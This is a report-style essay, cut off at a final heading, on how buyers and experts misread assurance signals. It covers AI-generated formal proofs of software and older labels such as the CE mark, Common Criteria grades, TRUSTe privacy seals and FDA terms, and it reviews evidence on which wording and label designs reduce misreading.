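Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem because it can cover every input of a given kind. Programmers often check software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but even a billion harmless inputs are still a sample. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs build on. The proof checker Rocq then confirmed each proof.

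According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a particular test program will finish normally on any input below a certain size.

| The proofs cover | They don't cover |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs that call the libraries | Code in the libraries that those programs never reach |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
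| Crashes, memory errors and failed built-in checks | Wrong answers that trigger none of these |
| Programs that do one thing at a time, on a model of a RISC-V chip and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Other chips, and programs that run several tasks at once |

A filter that let every message through would never crash, so Marlow could have a valid proof of this kind for a useless product. The proofs also concern the compiled program, the version translated into instructions for one type of chip. Proofs for RISC-V don't automatically carry over to the x86 version of the same library, and x86 chips are much more widely used (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip's team has published a proof for an x86 program, so this limit may not last. Claude also fixed some bugs along the way, and a proof about the repaired code doesn't protect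 people who still run the old copy.

Anthropic describes the result as a proof of "security properties", and its write-up has a section on limitations. In the headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) writes that the proofs "verify 123 open source libraries", which suggests that the libraries are correct. Smith's summary below the headline uses "security properties", so here too the overstatement is in the line that most people see.

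Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but argues that the old shorthand relied on proofs being rare. When a proof took experts years, readers could assume that the experts had chosen a property worth proving and that other researchers had examined the work closely. AI has made proofs so easy to produce that neither assumption is safe. The checker confirms that the proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the property matters and whether the model of the chip and the operating system is accurate.

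Readers of a proof also have to trust the software that the proven program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in the runtime of Lean, the language of the program and its proof. The proof didn't cover the runtime, so the program could have every property proved about it and still run on faulty software.

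Readers have publicly overrated this kind of evidence. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had translated one of the company's software kits into formal language and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that some people who replied thought verification now takes only a prompt, while others dismissed the result entirely. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that does formal verification, so they have an interest in it staying difficult, but their objection holds. The bugs were real and finding them was useful, but finding them didn't show that the repaired code was correct or how many bugs were left.

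## What happened when other fields relied on marks, grades and seals?

Most labels for AI products are only a few years old, so nobody knows how buyers will treat them once they are widespread. Older labels include the CE mark on European goods, the Common Criteria grades for software security, privacy seals on websites and the terms American regulators use for medical products. All of them had official definitions from early on, but people still misread them, for different reasons.

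### The CE mark

The CE mark, which the EU's AI Act will extend to high-risk AI systems, already appears on toys, phones, bicycle helmets and many other goods. The letters are the same whether the mark rests on a notified body's assessment or on the maker's own declaration. According to Business Companion, a British guide for traders, the maker's declaration requires no independent testing or review.

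The notified body's four-digit number appears only if that body took part in checking production. If the body examined a prototype and left production to the maker, as often happens with toys, there is no number. A shopper who knows the code can therefore learn something from a number, but a missing number doesn't show whether a notified body examined a prototype.

Most shoppers don't know what the CE mark means. For Eurobarometer's *Consumer Empowerment* (2011), interviewers across the EU showed people the mark and ten possible meanings. Although 66% said they were familiar with it, only 25% chose the right answer, that the product complies with EU law. A third thought it meant "made in the EU".

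Familiarity with the mark didn't help much. Among people who knew it, 34% gave the right answer and 41% chose "made in the EU". Among those who didn't know it, only 8% were right, but 64% said they had no idea. After years of seeing the mark, many people seem to have picked up a wrong answer where they would otherwise have had none. But 82% of people familiar with another symbol in the survey, a warning that a product can harm health if misused, understood it.

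Thinking that the CE mark on a kettle means it was made in Europe is a fairly harmless mistake, but it would be worse to think that an independent laboratory had tested it. BEUC and ANEC's *Dangerous consumer products with CE marking* (2017), a letter from two European consumer groups, claims that "a lot of consumers" make this second mistake, and cites the Eurobarometer survey. The survey is weak support for the claim, because only 13% of respondents chose any meaning other than the right one or "made in the EU", so at most 13% can have chosen independent testing.

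Even someone who knows that the CE mark stands for compliance with EU law may assume that an official confirmed it. British focus groups suggest that some people do. In *Product Safety and Consumers*, a 2022 study by the UK's product safety regulator (OPSS), one parent was happy to buy a CE-marked product because it had been "tested and passed European safety checks". In the accompanying survey, 22% of adults could pick out the mark's definition and 45% said they didn't know.

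The BSI Kitemark is a stronger label than the CE mark. It always means that a certification body has tested and checked the product against a recognised standard, while the CE mark often rests on the maker's word. Yet in an earlier wave of OPSS's *Public Attitudes Tracker*, people buying electrical appliances were about as likely to look for the CE mark (40%) as the Kitemark (37%). Few could correctly define either the CE mark (24%) or the Kitemark (21%).

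Some of the trust in the CE mark comes from its age. When Britain introduced its own version, UKCA, after leaving the EU, one focus-group participant said, "Until I see the symbol on a lot of products, I wouldn't trust it." But how often a mark appears has no bearing on how carefully it is awarded, and a fake can benefit from the same familiarity. When Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, showed 984 people a real CE mark beside a fake, 49% failed to recognise the real one, about the same as if they had guessed.

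The CE mark doesn't guarantee that a product is safe. *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2017) reports that an average of 800 products a year covered by the CE system have to be taken off the European market because they are unsafe or unhealthy. These may be a tiny fraction of all products sold with the mark, so a shopper can't use the figure to judge how risky a given product is.

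After a wave of recalls of CE-marked toys in 2007, the European Parliament asked whether a separate safety mark would help. The European Commission's *Feasibility of a consumer safety mark* (2008) advised against it, because a voluntary safety mark next to the CE mark would suggest that products without it were less safe, although the law allows "only one level of safety". Of the 107 market authorities that answered the Commission's questionnaire, only 12% thought such a mark could have prevented the toy recalls.

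The Commission was probably right that another logo would have added to the confusion, but its argument about a single level of safety doesn't address the strength of the evidence. Buyers may have much better evidence that one toy meets a requirement than that another does, even though both must meet it. A mark could show that difference without implying that unsafe toys are legal. The Commission's better objection to relying on outside checks was that many of the dangerous products authorities found also had third-party certificates.

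The EU kept the mark unchanged but introduced tighter rules for notified bodies, more border checks and more cooperation between national authorities. The Commission also planned a campaign to explain the mark to the public. Consumer groups thought this made things worse. In a letter to the Commission, Goyens and Russell (2012), who ran BEUC and ANEC, objected to presenting the CE mark to consumers as a safety mark. They counted almost 250 European alerts about unsafe toys so far that year, most of them for toys with the mark.

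BEUC and ANEC want to move the mark from products to the technical file, where inspectors would see it but shoppers wouldn't. The EU has moved a little in that direction. The European Commission (2026) said in March that it planned to introduce a digital product passport, a single electronic container for a product's compliance information, starting with batteries in February 2027. Inspectors could then find the documents quickly, though shoppers would still have to look them up.

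### Windows 2000 and the Common Criteria

The CE mark conceals how much checking took place. Common Criteria grades report it, and buyers have taken the grade for something else.

Governments developed the Common Criteria in the 1990s so that an IT product evaluated in one country wouldn't need a second evaluation in another. The maker writes a security target, which describes what the product protects, which threats it should resist and the conditions the maker assumes it will be used in. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that target, and a national body issues the certificate.

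The certificate usually includes an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product's security functions work as described. At EAL4 it also examines the design, some of the source code and how the maker develops the product. EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. At every level, the maker's security target determines what the laboratory evaluates.

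Suppose Marlow claims in its security target only that its filter keeps an accurate log of every message. A laboratory could evaluate that claim at EAL6. A competitor might claim that its filter withstands attempts to extract customer data, and get an EAL2. The competitor's certificate would be more relevant to most shops, despite its lower level.

Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, with an added requirement for fixing flaws. This was about as high as general-purpose operating systems went. But its security target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements that assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed" community of users. The profile covers accidental and casual attempts to get around security, and explicitly excludes use against determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that any computers the system communicates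 with are under the same management, which rules out almost everything on the internet.

The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft had paid for a deeper evaluation than it needed. The extra depth gave buyers more reason to believe that Windows 2000 met the profile, but it didn't make the profile more demanding.

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP, without users having to open anything. This didn't contradict Windows 2000's security certificate, because the evaluators had never concluded that the system could resist attacks by strangers on an open network, which most owners needed it to do.

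There seems to be no survey of how many buyers misread the grade. The best evidence of misreading is that specialists felt they had to correct it. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* soon after the certificate came out. He explained that, in practice, the profile's assumptions meant keeping the machine off the internet, not using email and installing only software from developers one trusted completely.

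The levels are partly related to resistance to attack, because evaluators also look for vulnerabilities and search harder at higher levels. At EAL4, under the version of the standard in force in 2002, they had to confirm that the product could withstand attackers with low skill and resources. A buyer can therefore reasonably use levels to compare two products with the same security target. The comparison can mislead when the targets differ or the buyer doesn't look at them.

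Governments have since reduced the role of the grade. The American scheme moved to detailed profiles and prescribed tests for each type of product, so makers have less freedom to choose an easy target. In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's certificates lowered the highest grade they recognise from EAL4 to EAL2, unless a product follows a shared profile. A European scheme that took effect in 2025 uses the levels "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly evaluators searched for exploitable weaknesses. These levels are closer to what buyers thought they were getting, though a "high" certificate still covers only what is in the security target.

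### Why untrustworthy websites had more privacy seals

A buyer can avoid the Windows 2000 mistake by reading the whole security target, but careful reading wasn't enough with privacy seals, because they tended to attract untrustworthy applicants.

TRUSTe, an American organisation founded in the 1990s, let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. A site had to publish a privacy policy, certify its own practices, accept a complaints procedure and pay up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal prominently. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, supported such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy rules.

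Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. For about half a million of the most visited websites, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software examined sites automatically. The software entered a new email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman treated a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests, and compared the results with the certifiers' membership lists.

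| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal, though nearly 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy.

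A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site with something to hide may gain a lot. Economists call this adverse selection. A strict certifier would turn the untrustworthy site away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and by one count it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

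Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn that the seal was a poor guide, and that its first members gave it a reputation that later ones could exploit. None of the 61 sites with a seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of sites with a seal in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. However, he judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so these figures can't show what the sites were doing in 1998.

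The link between the seal and untrustworthiness could arise because sites with sign-up forms and downloads have more ways to fail the tests and may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman compared only these sites, the link was weaker but still statistically significant. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or forbid it to distribute adware.

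Edelman gives the example of Maxmoolah.com, a site that offered "free" gifts and had the TRUSTe seal. Its privacy policy allowed it to share users' email addresses, and a test address given to the site received 485 different emails a week. Visitors who took the seal to mean that their data would stay private had misunderstood it, and the site benefited from their mistake.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, which Edelman had circulated before publication. It said its process was rigorous because 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every successful site had to make changes first. Edelman could still be right even if both claims are true. If applicants are worse than average to begin with, the sites that remain after 12% are turned away may be too.

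Edelman attributes the better results of the BBBOnLine seal to stricter entry. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. There were only three failures among 287 sites, so the advantage over sites without a seal could be due to chance. Strict entry also slowed certification. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and reported issuing only 631 certificates. It closed the privacy programme to newcomers after Edelman had drafted his paper, while the less demanding seal continued.

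Most of the evidence about how visitors read these seals is indirect. Edelman cites research on price-comparison sites, which found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Websites could also test the effect by showing the seal to only some visitors, and hundreds kept paying for it.

In November 2014 the FTC took action against TRUSTe over a different failing. It alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The agency said, "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" (Bailey, 2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*).

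TRUSTe settled, and the final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process. TRUSTe also paid $200,000. That is less than $200 for each check it had allegedly missed, while a site's yearly fee could be 40 times as much. The order made the seal a more accurate sign of how often TRUSTe checked its members, but it didn't make TRUSTe tighten its entry standards, which Edelman had identified as the problem.

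### "Registered", "cleared", "approved" and "breakthrough"

Medical products in the United States undergo much stricter checks than websites did. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell most medicines and many devices. Confusion about these decisions arises largely because the agency gives precise legal meanings to words that people use loosely.

| Term | What has happened |
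|---|---|
| Registered | The company has told the FDA where it operates and listed its devices. The FDA has not assessed them |
| Cleared | The FDA has agreed that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| Approved | The FDA has reviewed evidence about the product itself and found it safe and effective enough for a stated use |
| Breakthrough | The FDA has agreed to help speed up development of a product for a serious condition, because early evidence suggests a large improvement on existing treatments |

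A product can get the breakthrough designation years before approval and then fail its trials, even though "breakthrough" is the most impressive of the four words in everyday English. "Cleared" could easily be taken to mean "approved", but a cleared device may never have been through a clinical trial. Its maker only has to show that it is similar enough to an older device, which may have reached the market the same way. In 2010, DePuy recalled a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared on the basis of such similarity. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, concluded in 2011 that clearance generally wasn't designed to establish that a device is safe and effective.

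The distinction between FDA clearance and approval matters for medical AI because the great majority of AI devices on the American market are cleared rather than approved. A brochure that advertises "FDA-approved AI" is therefore usually wrong, even if the company did not intend to mislead.

Even "approved", the strongest of the four, leads people to expect too much. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, so it can approve a drug with modest benefits, or one with severe side effects if the disease is bad enough. But when Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed almost 3,000 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

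Researchers have studied the label "breakthrough" most directly. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues gave about 600 people short descriptions of a new drug. All the descriptions gave the same facts, but some also called the drug a "breakthrough" or "promising". Either word made people more likely to think the drug was very effective and the evidence for it was strong. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the words must have caused the difference.

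Doctors misread the term "breakthrough" too. Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues surveyed nearly 700 American physicians for *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (2016). About half wrongly believed that a drug needs strong evidence, such as randomised trials, to earn the breakthrough designation, when preliminary evidence is enough. When the survey described two drugs as otherwise equivalent, more than nine in ten preferred the one with the breakthrough label. Some may have used the label only to break a tie, so this doesn't show how they would choose if the other drug had better trial results.

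"Registered" and "cleared" have had less attention, and no published experiment seems to compare what patients infer from all four terms. There is better evidence that companies exploit "registered". Federal rules forbid companies to suggest that registering with the FDA amounts to official approval, and the agency doesn't issue registration certificates. Yet in 2021 it wrote to 25 firms that were producing official-looking certificates for device makers. These certificates, some of which carry the FDA's logo, show only that someone filled in a registration form.

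The FDA has responded to the confusion mainly by enforcing these rules and explaining the terms on its website, but the terms remain in use. In December 2016, a year after the trial of the word "breakthrough" and a few months after the survey of doctors, Congress created a programme to speed up the review of promising medical devices and named it the Breakthrough Devices Program.

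## Which changes in wording, design and rules have reduced misreading?

Researchers can show that a remedy reduces misreading only by giving readers a task with a better and a worse answer and checking whether the remedy leads more of them to the better one. Few of the remedies in use have passed such a test, and the tests below all come from outside AI.

| Remedy | Tests on readers | Result |
|---|---|---|
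| Numbers beside probability words | Randomised experiments by several teams, one of them in 24 countries | More readers understood the intended probability |
| Short explanations and one-page summaries of drugs | National randomised trials, mostly by the same two researchers | More readers chose the better drug |
| Graded food labels | Ranking tests in 12 countries and a trial in 60 supermarkets | Much better rankings, slightly healthier shopping |
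| Security labels on connected devices | Experiments on perceived risk | Readers mostly reacted in the right direction |
| Standard disclaimers | Reviews of studies on supplements and advertising | Little or no benefit, and sometimes harm |
| Reserved words, public registers and bans on unsupported labels | Apparently none | Unknown |

### Numbers beside probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90%, for example, and "unlikely" means less than 33%. Every report includes a table of these meanings.

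*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the largest test of how people read these words. Budescu and colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the scientists had in mind. One group could consult the table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

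In every country studied, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. The vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Including the numbers in the sentence alongside the words raised average agreement with the IPCC's meanings from 27% to 40%, and doubled it for the most extreme words.

Agreement of 40% is still poor, possibly in part because the IPCC's definitions overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that counts as "very likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) used the American intelligence agencies' definitions, which don't overlap. Its 924 participants read sentences from intelligence reports in one of four formats.

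| Format | Overlap with the intended range | Best guesses inside the intended range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of meanings | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the reader points at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap measures how closely the reader's range matches the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

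The link had little effect because fewer than half of the people who had it clicked on it, and those who did looked up an average of two of the eight sentences. An AI developer that defines its terms in an appendix should expect most readers to miss the definitions.

Participants who saw the range printed in the sentence could copy it, so the 82% doesn't show deep understanding. Copying is good enough if the aim is for readers to end up with the number the writer meant, though nearly one guess in five still fell outside the range.

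A probability given as a number may not need a word beside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people an intelligence forecast in words, in numbers or in both. People understood the combination better than words alone, but no better than numbers alone. Mandel and Irwin also describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment, in which people overestimated the risk far more when the number came with a word such as "common".

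Calling an outcome "unlikely" can make readers think scientists disagree about it. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants imagined a scientist at a round-table discussion describing a rise in temperature. When the scientist called it "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist disagreed with the others and 22% thought the scientist agreed. When the scientist said there was "a small possibility", 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 47% thought the scientist agreed. Yet participants thought both phrases meant a probability of roughly 20%. In a later experiment, a forecast of "10–33%" also suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did.

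If these results carry over to Anthropic's "very unlikely" rating for severe misalignment, some readers will think the risk is higher than the company means, and some will suspect that the experts disagree about it.

Another remedy is to define words the way people already use them. Budescu and colleagues used answers from Americans to find the ranges that best matched people's everyday sense of the four IPCC phrases, then checked those ranges against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own, without readers having to learn anything. The same approach could work for a word like "validated", which people in the British focus groups took to mean checked by someone independent.

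Many organisations resist stating probabilities as numbers because numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that tried them for eight years. Analysts disliked the numbers at first but got used to them, and the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements in the reports. The objection still has some force for AI, because a developer that writes "very unlikely (below 5%)" has made its meaning clear, but the 5% may be little more than a guess.

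### Explaining what an approval means

In their 2011 survey on FDA approval, Schwartz and Woloshin also tested a remedy by giving some of the 2,944 participants brief explanations of two weaknesses in the evidence for approved drugs. One was that a drug may have been tested only on a surrogate outcome (a stand-in such as cholesterol level) and not on what patients care about, such as heart attacks. The other was that doctors have had less time to observe the safety of new drugs.

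Everyone then chose between pairs of drugs. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, give the results:

| Better choice | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that reduced heart attacks, over one that only lowered cholesterol | 59% | 71% |
| An older drug, over an equally effective new one | 34% | 53% |

This is stronger evidence than a rise in trust or satisfaction, because one drug in each pair had better evidence behind it. A few sentences led about one person in eight to make a better choice in the first case and one in five in the second. But nearly half of those who read the explanation still chose the new drug.

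Schwartz and Woloshin's Drug Facts Box had an even larger effect. It is a one-page table that shows how often patients improved or had side effects with and without a drug. The box for Abilify as an add-on treatment for depression shows that an extra 11% of patients had a clinically important response and an extra 21% developed severe restlessness. Advertisements for the drug gave no figures for how well it worked.

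In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with these boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. In another study, 274 people answered an average of four out of five questions correctly about a nine-row table, so the boxes also helped people understand the figures. However, Schwartz and Woloshin designed the boxes, ran the trials and held shares in Informulary, a company they founded, so a trial by independent researchers would make the case stronger.

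The FDA's advisers and Congress both asked the agency to consider using the boxes. In 2013, Schwartz and Woloshin complained that the FDA wanted another three to five years to study the evidence. More recent interviews with cancer patients, in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, suggest that the confusion persists, as some patients thought approval meant that a drug was better than the standard treatment.

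A newer test of short explanations is harder to interpret. In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla asked 1,105 American adults in 2025 to imagine having advanced lung cancer. They saw a table of a new drug's benefits and risks and said whether they would take it. Each then read one statement about a gap in the evidence, for example, that the drug had been shown only to shrink tumours and might not help patients feel better or live longer. The share who said they would probably take the drug fell from 67.4% to 57.3%.

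The study doesn't quite show that such statements improve understanding or decisions, though Cherla concludes that they do. The share who felt certain that the drug would work well fell only from 37.1% to 34.5%, which could be chance. And the question of whether to take the drug had no right answer, because refusing it isn't clearly better for someone with few options left.

The study also had no group that answered twice without reading a statement. Cherla's odds ratio implies that, after reading about a weakness in the evidence, about 167 people went from willing to unwilling and about 56 went from unwilling to willing. Some people evidently change their answers for reasons other than the weakness they read about, and a comparison group would have shown how many.

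Explanations may also help specialists, though perhaps only partly. Pink Sheet's *Pitching Drugs To Physicians* reports on an FDA study of sales material for cancer drugs. When the material disclosed a trial's limitations, doctors judged the data more appropriately, but their overall view of the drug's benefits didn't change. Similarly, a buyer might read that nobody had tested Marlow's filter on attachments, agree that this was a gap, and still think just as well of the filter.

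Replacing a label with its definition might work better than adding a caveat. In the survey described in Petrie-Flom Center's *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (2016), 94% of doctors chose a "breakthrough" drug over one with promising early results that had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. The second description is essentially what "breakthrough" means, so the doctors were choosing between a label and its definition.

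### The disclaimer on dietary supplements

American supplement makers can claim that a product supports "heart health" without FDA approval. But they must print a notice that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

The disclaimer on supplements is accurate, but consumers mostly ignore it and wrongly believe that the government vouches for the products, according to a review of 11 studies summarised in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, reports that people who saw the disclaimer rated a supplement's safety no differently from people who didn't, and that many dismissed it as something companies print to protect themselves from lawsuits.

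The claims beside the notice still mislead people. EMJ's *Supplement Labels Overstate Heart Health Benefits* reports a large survey in which phrases such as "heart health" led consumers to believe that a supplement could prevent or treat serious conditions, which is nearly the opposite of what the notice says.

Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label Rules* reports that the FDA may relax the rules on the notice, and warns that more consumers could then assume a regulator had endorsed the claims. But if the review is right, many consumers already assume this, so a less visible notice would make little difference.

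Disclaimers can also lead people to make worse choices. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reviewed 18 experiments and found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers help consumers. In their own experiment for a Florida court case, they showed 317 people advertisements from two dentists who offered implants, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who saw the required disclaimer were more likely to recommend the dentist without the credentials.

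Two differences may explain why short explanations of drug evidence worked when these disclaimers didn't. People in the drug trials saw the explanation when they were about to choose, while the supplement notice is in small print on a bottle. The explanations also gave people a reason to prefer one drug, whereas "not evaluated by the FDA" doesn't explain why that matters. Nobody seems to have tested which one is responsible. The comparisons that accountants add to limited-assurance reports partly worked, since they helped informed readers more than others.

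### Graded labels on food and devices

Nutri-Score, a food label used in France and several other European countries, grades the overall nutritional quality of products from A (dark green) to E (red), so shoppers don't have to weigh sugar against fibre themselves.

Egnell and colleagues (2018) compared Nutri-Score with four other labels in an experiment with about 12,000 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one. Nutri-Score improved the rankings most overall. A label that listed each nutrient as a share of the recommended daily intake improved them least, even though it contained more information. Some of the researchers had helped to develop Nutri-Score, but the ranking task had correct answers and was the same for every label.

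Dubois and colleagues (2021) put four kinds of label on 1,266 products in French supermarkets and analysed almost 1.7 million purchases. On average, the effects of the labels were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score did best again, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%. Sales of the other products didn't change, and the nutritional quality of the labelled food in people's baskets improved by only 2.5%.

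Part of that difference reflects preference rather than understanding, because a shopper can know what an E means and still want the crisps. But shoppers are also in a hurry, and no researcher is asking them to look at the label. Participants in nearly all the other experiments in this section gave their full attention, so those effects would probably shrink in everyday use too.

People's opinion of a label is a poor guide to whether they understand it. The AI practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed liked an energy-style label for AI models but repeatedly misunderstood its information about robustness, so researchers who had asked only for opinions would have judged the label a success.

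Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 people statements from a proposed privacy and security label for connected devices, such as smart speakers, and asked how the information changed their view of the risk and their willingness to buy. People generally saw more risk in statements that described riskier practices, such as selling their data, though some were put off by safer options that sounded less convenient. The information therefore generally moved people in the right direction, but the study doesn't show that they could say what the device did or how large the risk was.

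In earlier work, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2020) asked experts what such a label should include. The experts' list was too long for a box, so the researchers proposed a short label on the package and a fuller one online. Specialists would find the longer version useful, but the experiment with intelligence reports suggests that most other buyers wouldn't open it. Anything that could change those buyers' decisions therefore needs to be on the package.

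Singapore already has a graded security label for connected devices. Its Cyber Security Agency introduced the scheme in 2020, with four levels:

| Level | Main requirement added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as unique default passwords and software updates | The maker's declaration |
| 2 | Secure design and development | The maker's declaration |
| 3 | Analysis of the software for known weaknesses | An outside laboratory |
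| 4 | Attempts to break into the device | An outside laboratory |

The device has to meet stricter requirements at each level, so a shopper who knows only that four is better than one will usually draw the right conclusion. But the evidence for levels 1 and 2 is only the maker's word, whereas from level 3 an outsider has to test the device, and the numbers don't show this change. There seems to be no published experiment on whether shoppers know about it, or on whether they mistake level 4 for a guarantee that nobody can hack the device.

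### Reserved words and public registers

Governments can also decide who may use a word. The American and Canadian governments do something close to this for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. A module counts as "validated" under the FIPS 140 standard only after an accredited laboratory has tested it and the two governments' joint programme has reviewed the results and issued a certificate.

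Each certificate has a number and an entry in a public register. The entry lists the module, the version, the systems on which the laboratory tested it, and whether the certificate is active, historical or revoked. A buyer can therefore check a claim of validation in a few minutes.

The label "FIPS compliant" requires no such check. A company may use it because its product contains a validated module, because it has followed the standard without having anyone test the result, or simply for marketing. NIST, which helps to run the programme, treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted.

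Ordinary readers probably don't know the difference between the two words, since the British focus groups found both "validation" and "legally compliant" reassuring. The system doesn't depend on ordinary readers, though, because American federal agencies must buy validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information, and their purchasing staff know to ask for the certificate number. No one seems to have tested how often buyers without that knowledge confuse the terms.

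A register makes false claims easier to catch, but someone has to look. It also can't correct a weak standard or a narrow test.

### Europe's ban on unsupported green labels

The European Union has gone further with environmental claims. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans sustainability labels unless a public authority set them up or they are based on a certification scheme. Companies can therefore no longer use a green leaf of their own design as a sustainability label without certification.

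The directive also requires the scheme to be open to all companies on fair terms, publish its requirements and have a procedure for withdrawing the label. The body that monitors companies must be independent of them and of the scheme's owner. If a similar law covered AI safety, AIUC-1 would probably have to change, because its owner also runs the technical tests.

Two other bans in the directive deal with errors that are common in claims about AI. A company may not make an environmental claim about a whole product or business when the claim is true of only one part. This in effect bans sellers from encouraging abstraction errors, but it doesn't cover readers who make them on their own. A company also may not advertise something as special when the law requires it of every product in the category.

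The directive covers labels about "environmental or social characteristics". A seal for "ethical AI" might count as social, depending on what it stood for, but a seal for resistance to hacking almost certainly wouldn't.

The European Commission justified the law with studies of the claims themselves. It found that more than half of the environmental claims it examined were vague, misleading or unfounded, and that about half of green labels had weak verification or none. These findings are good reasons to act against sellers, but they don't show that consumers will read the remaining labels correctly, and the ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. The ban might even lead people to trust the surviving labels too much, because a scheme can meet all the conditions on independence and still set a low standard.

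### American deception law and AI

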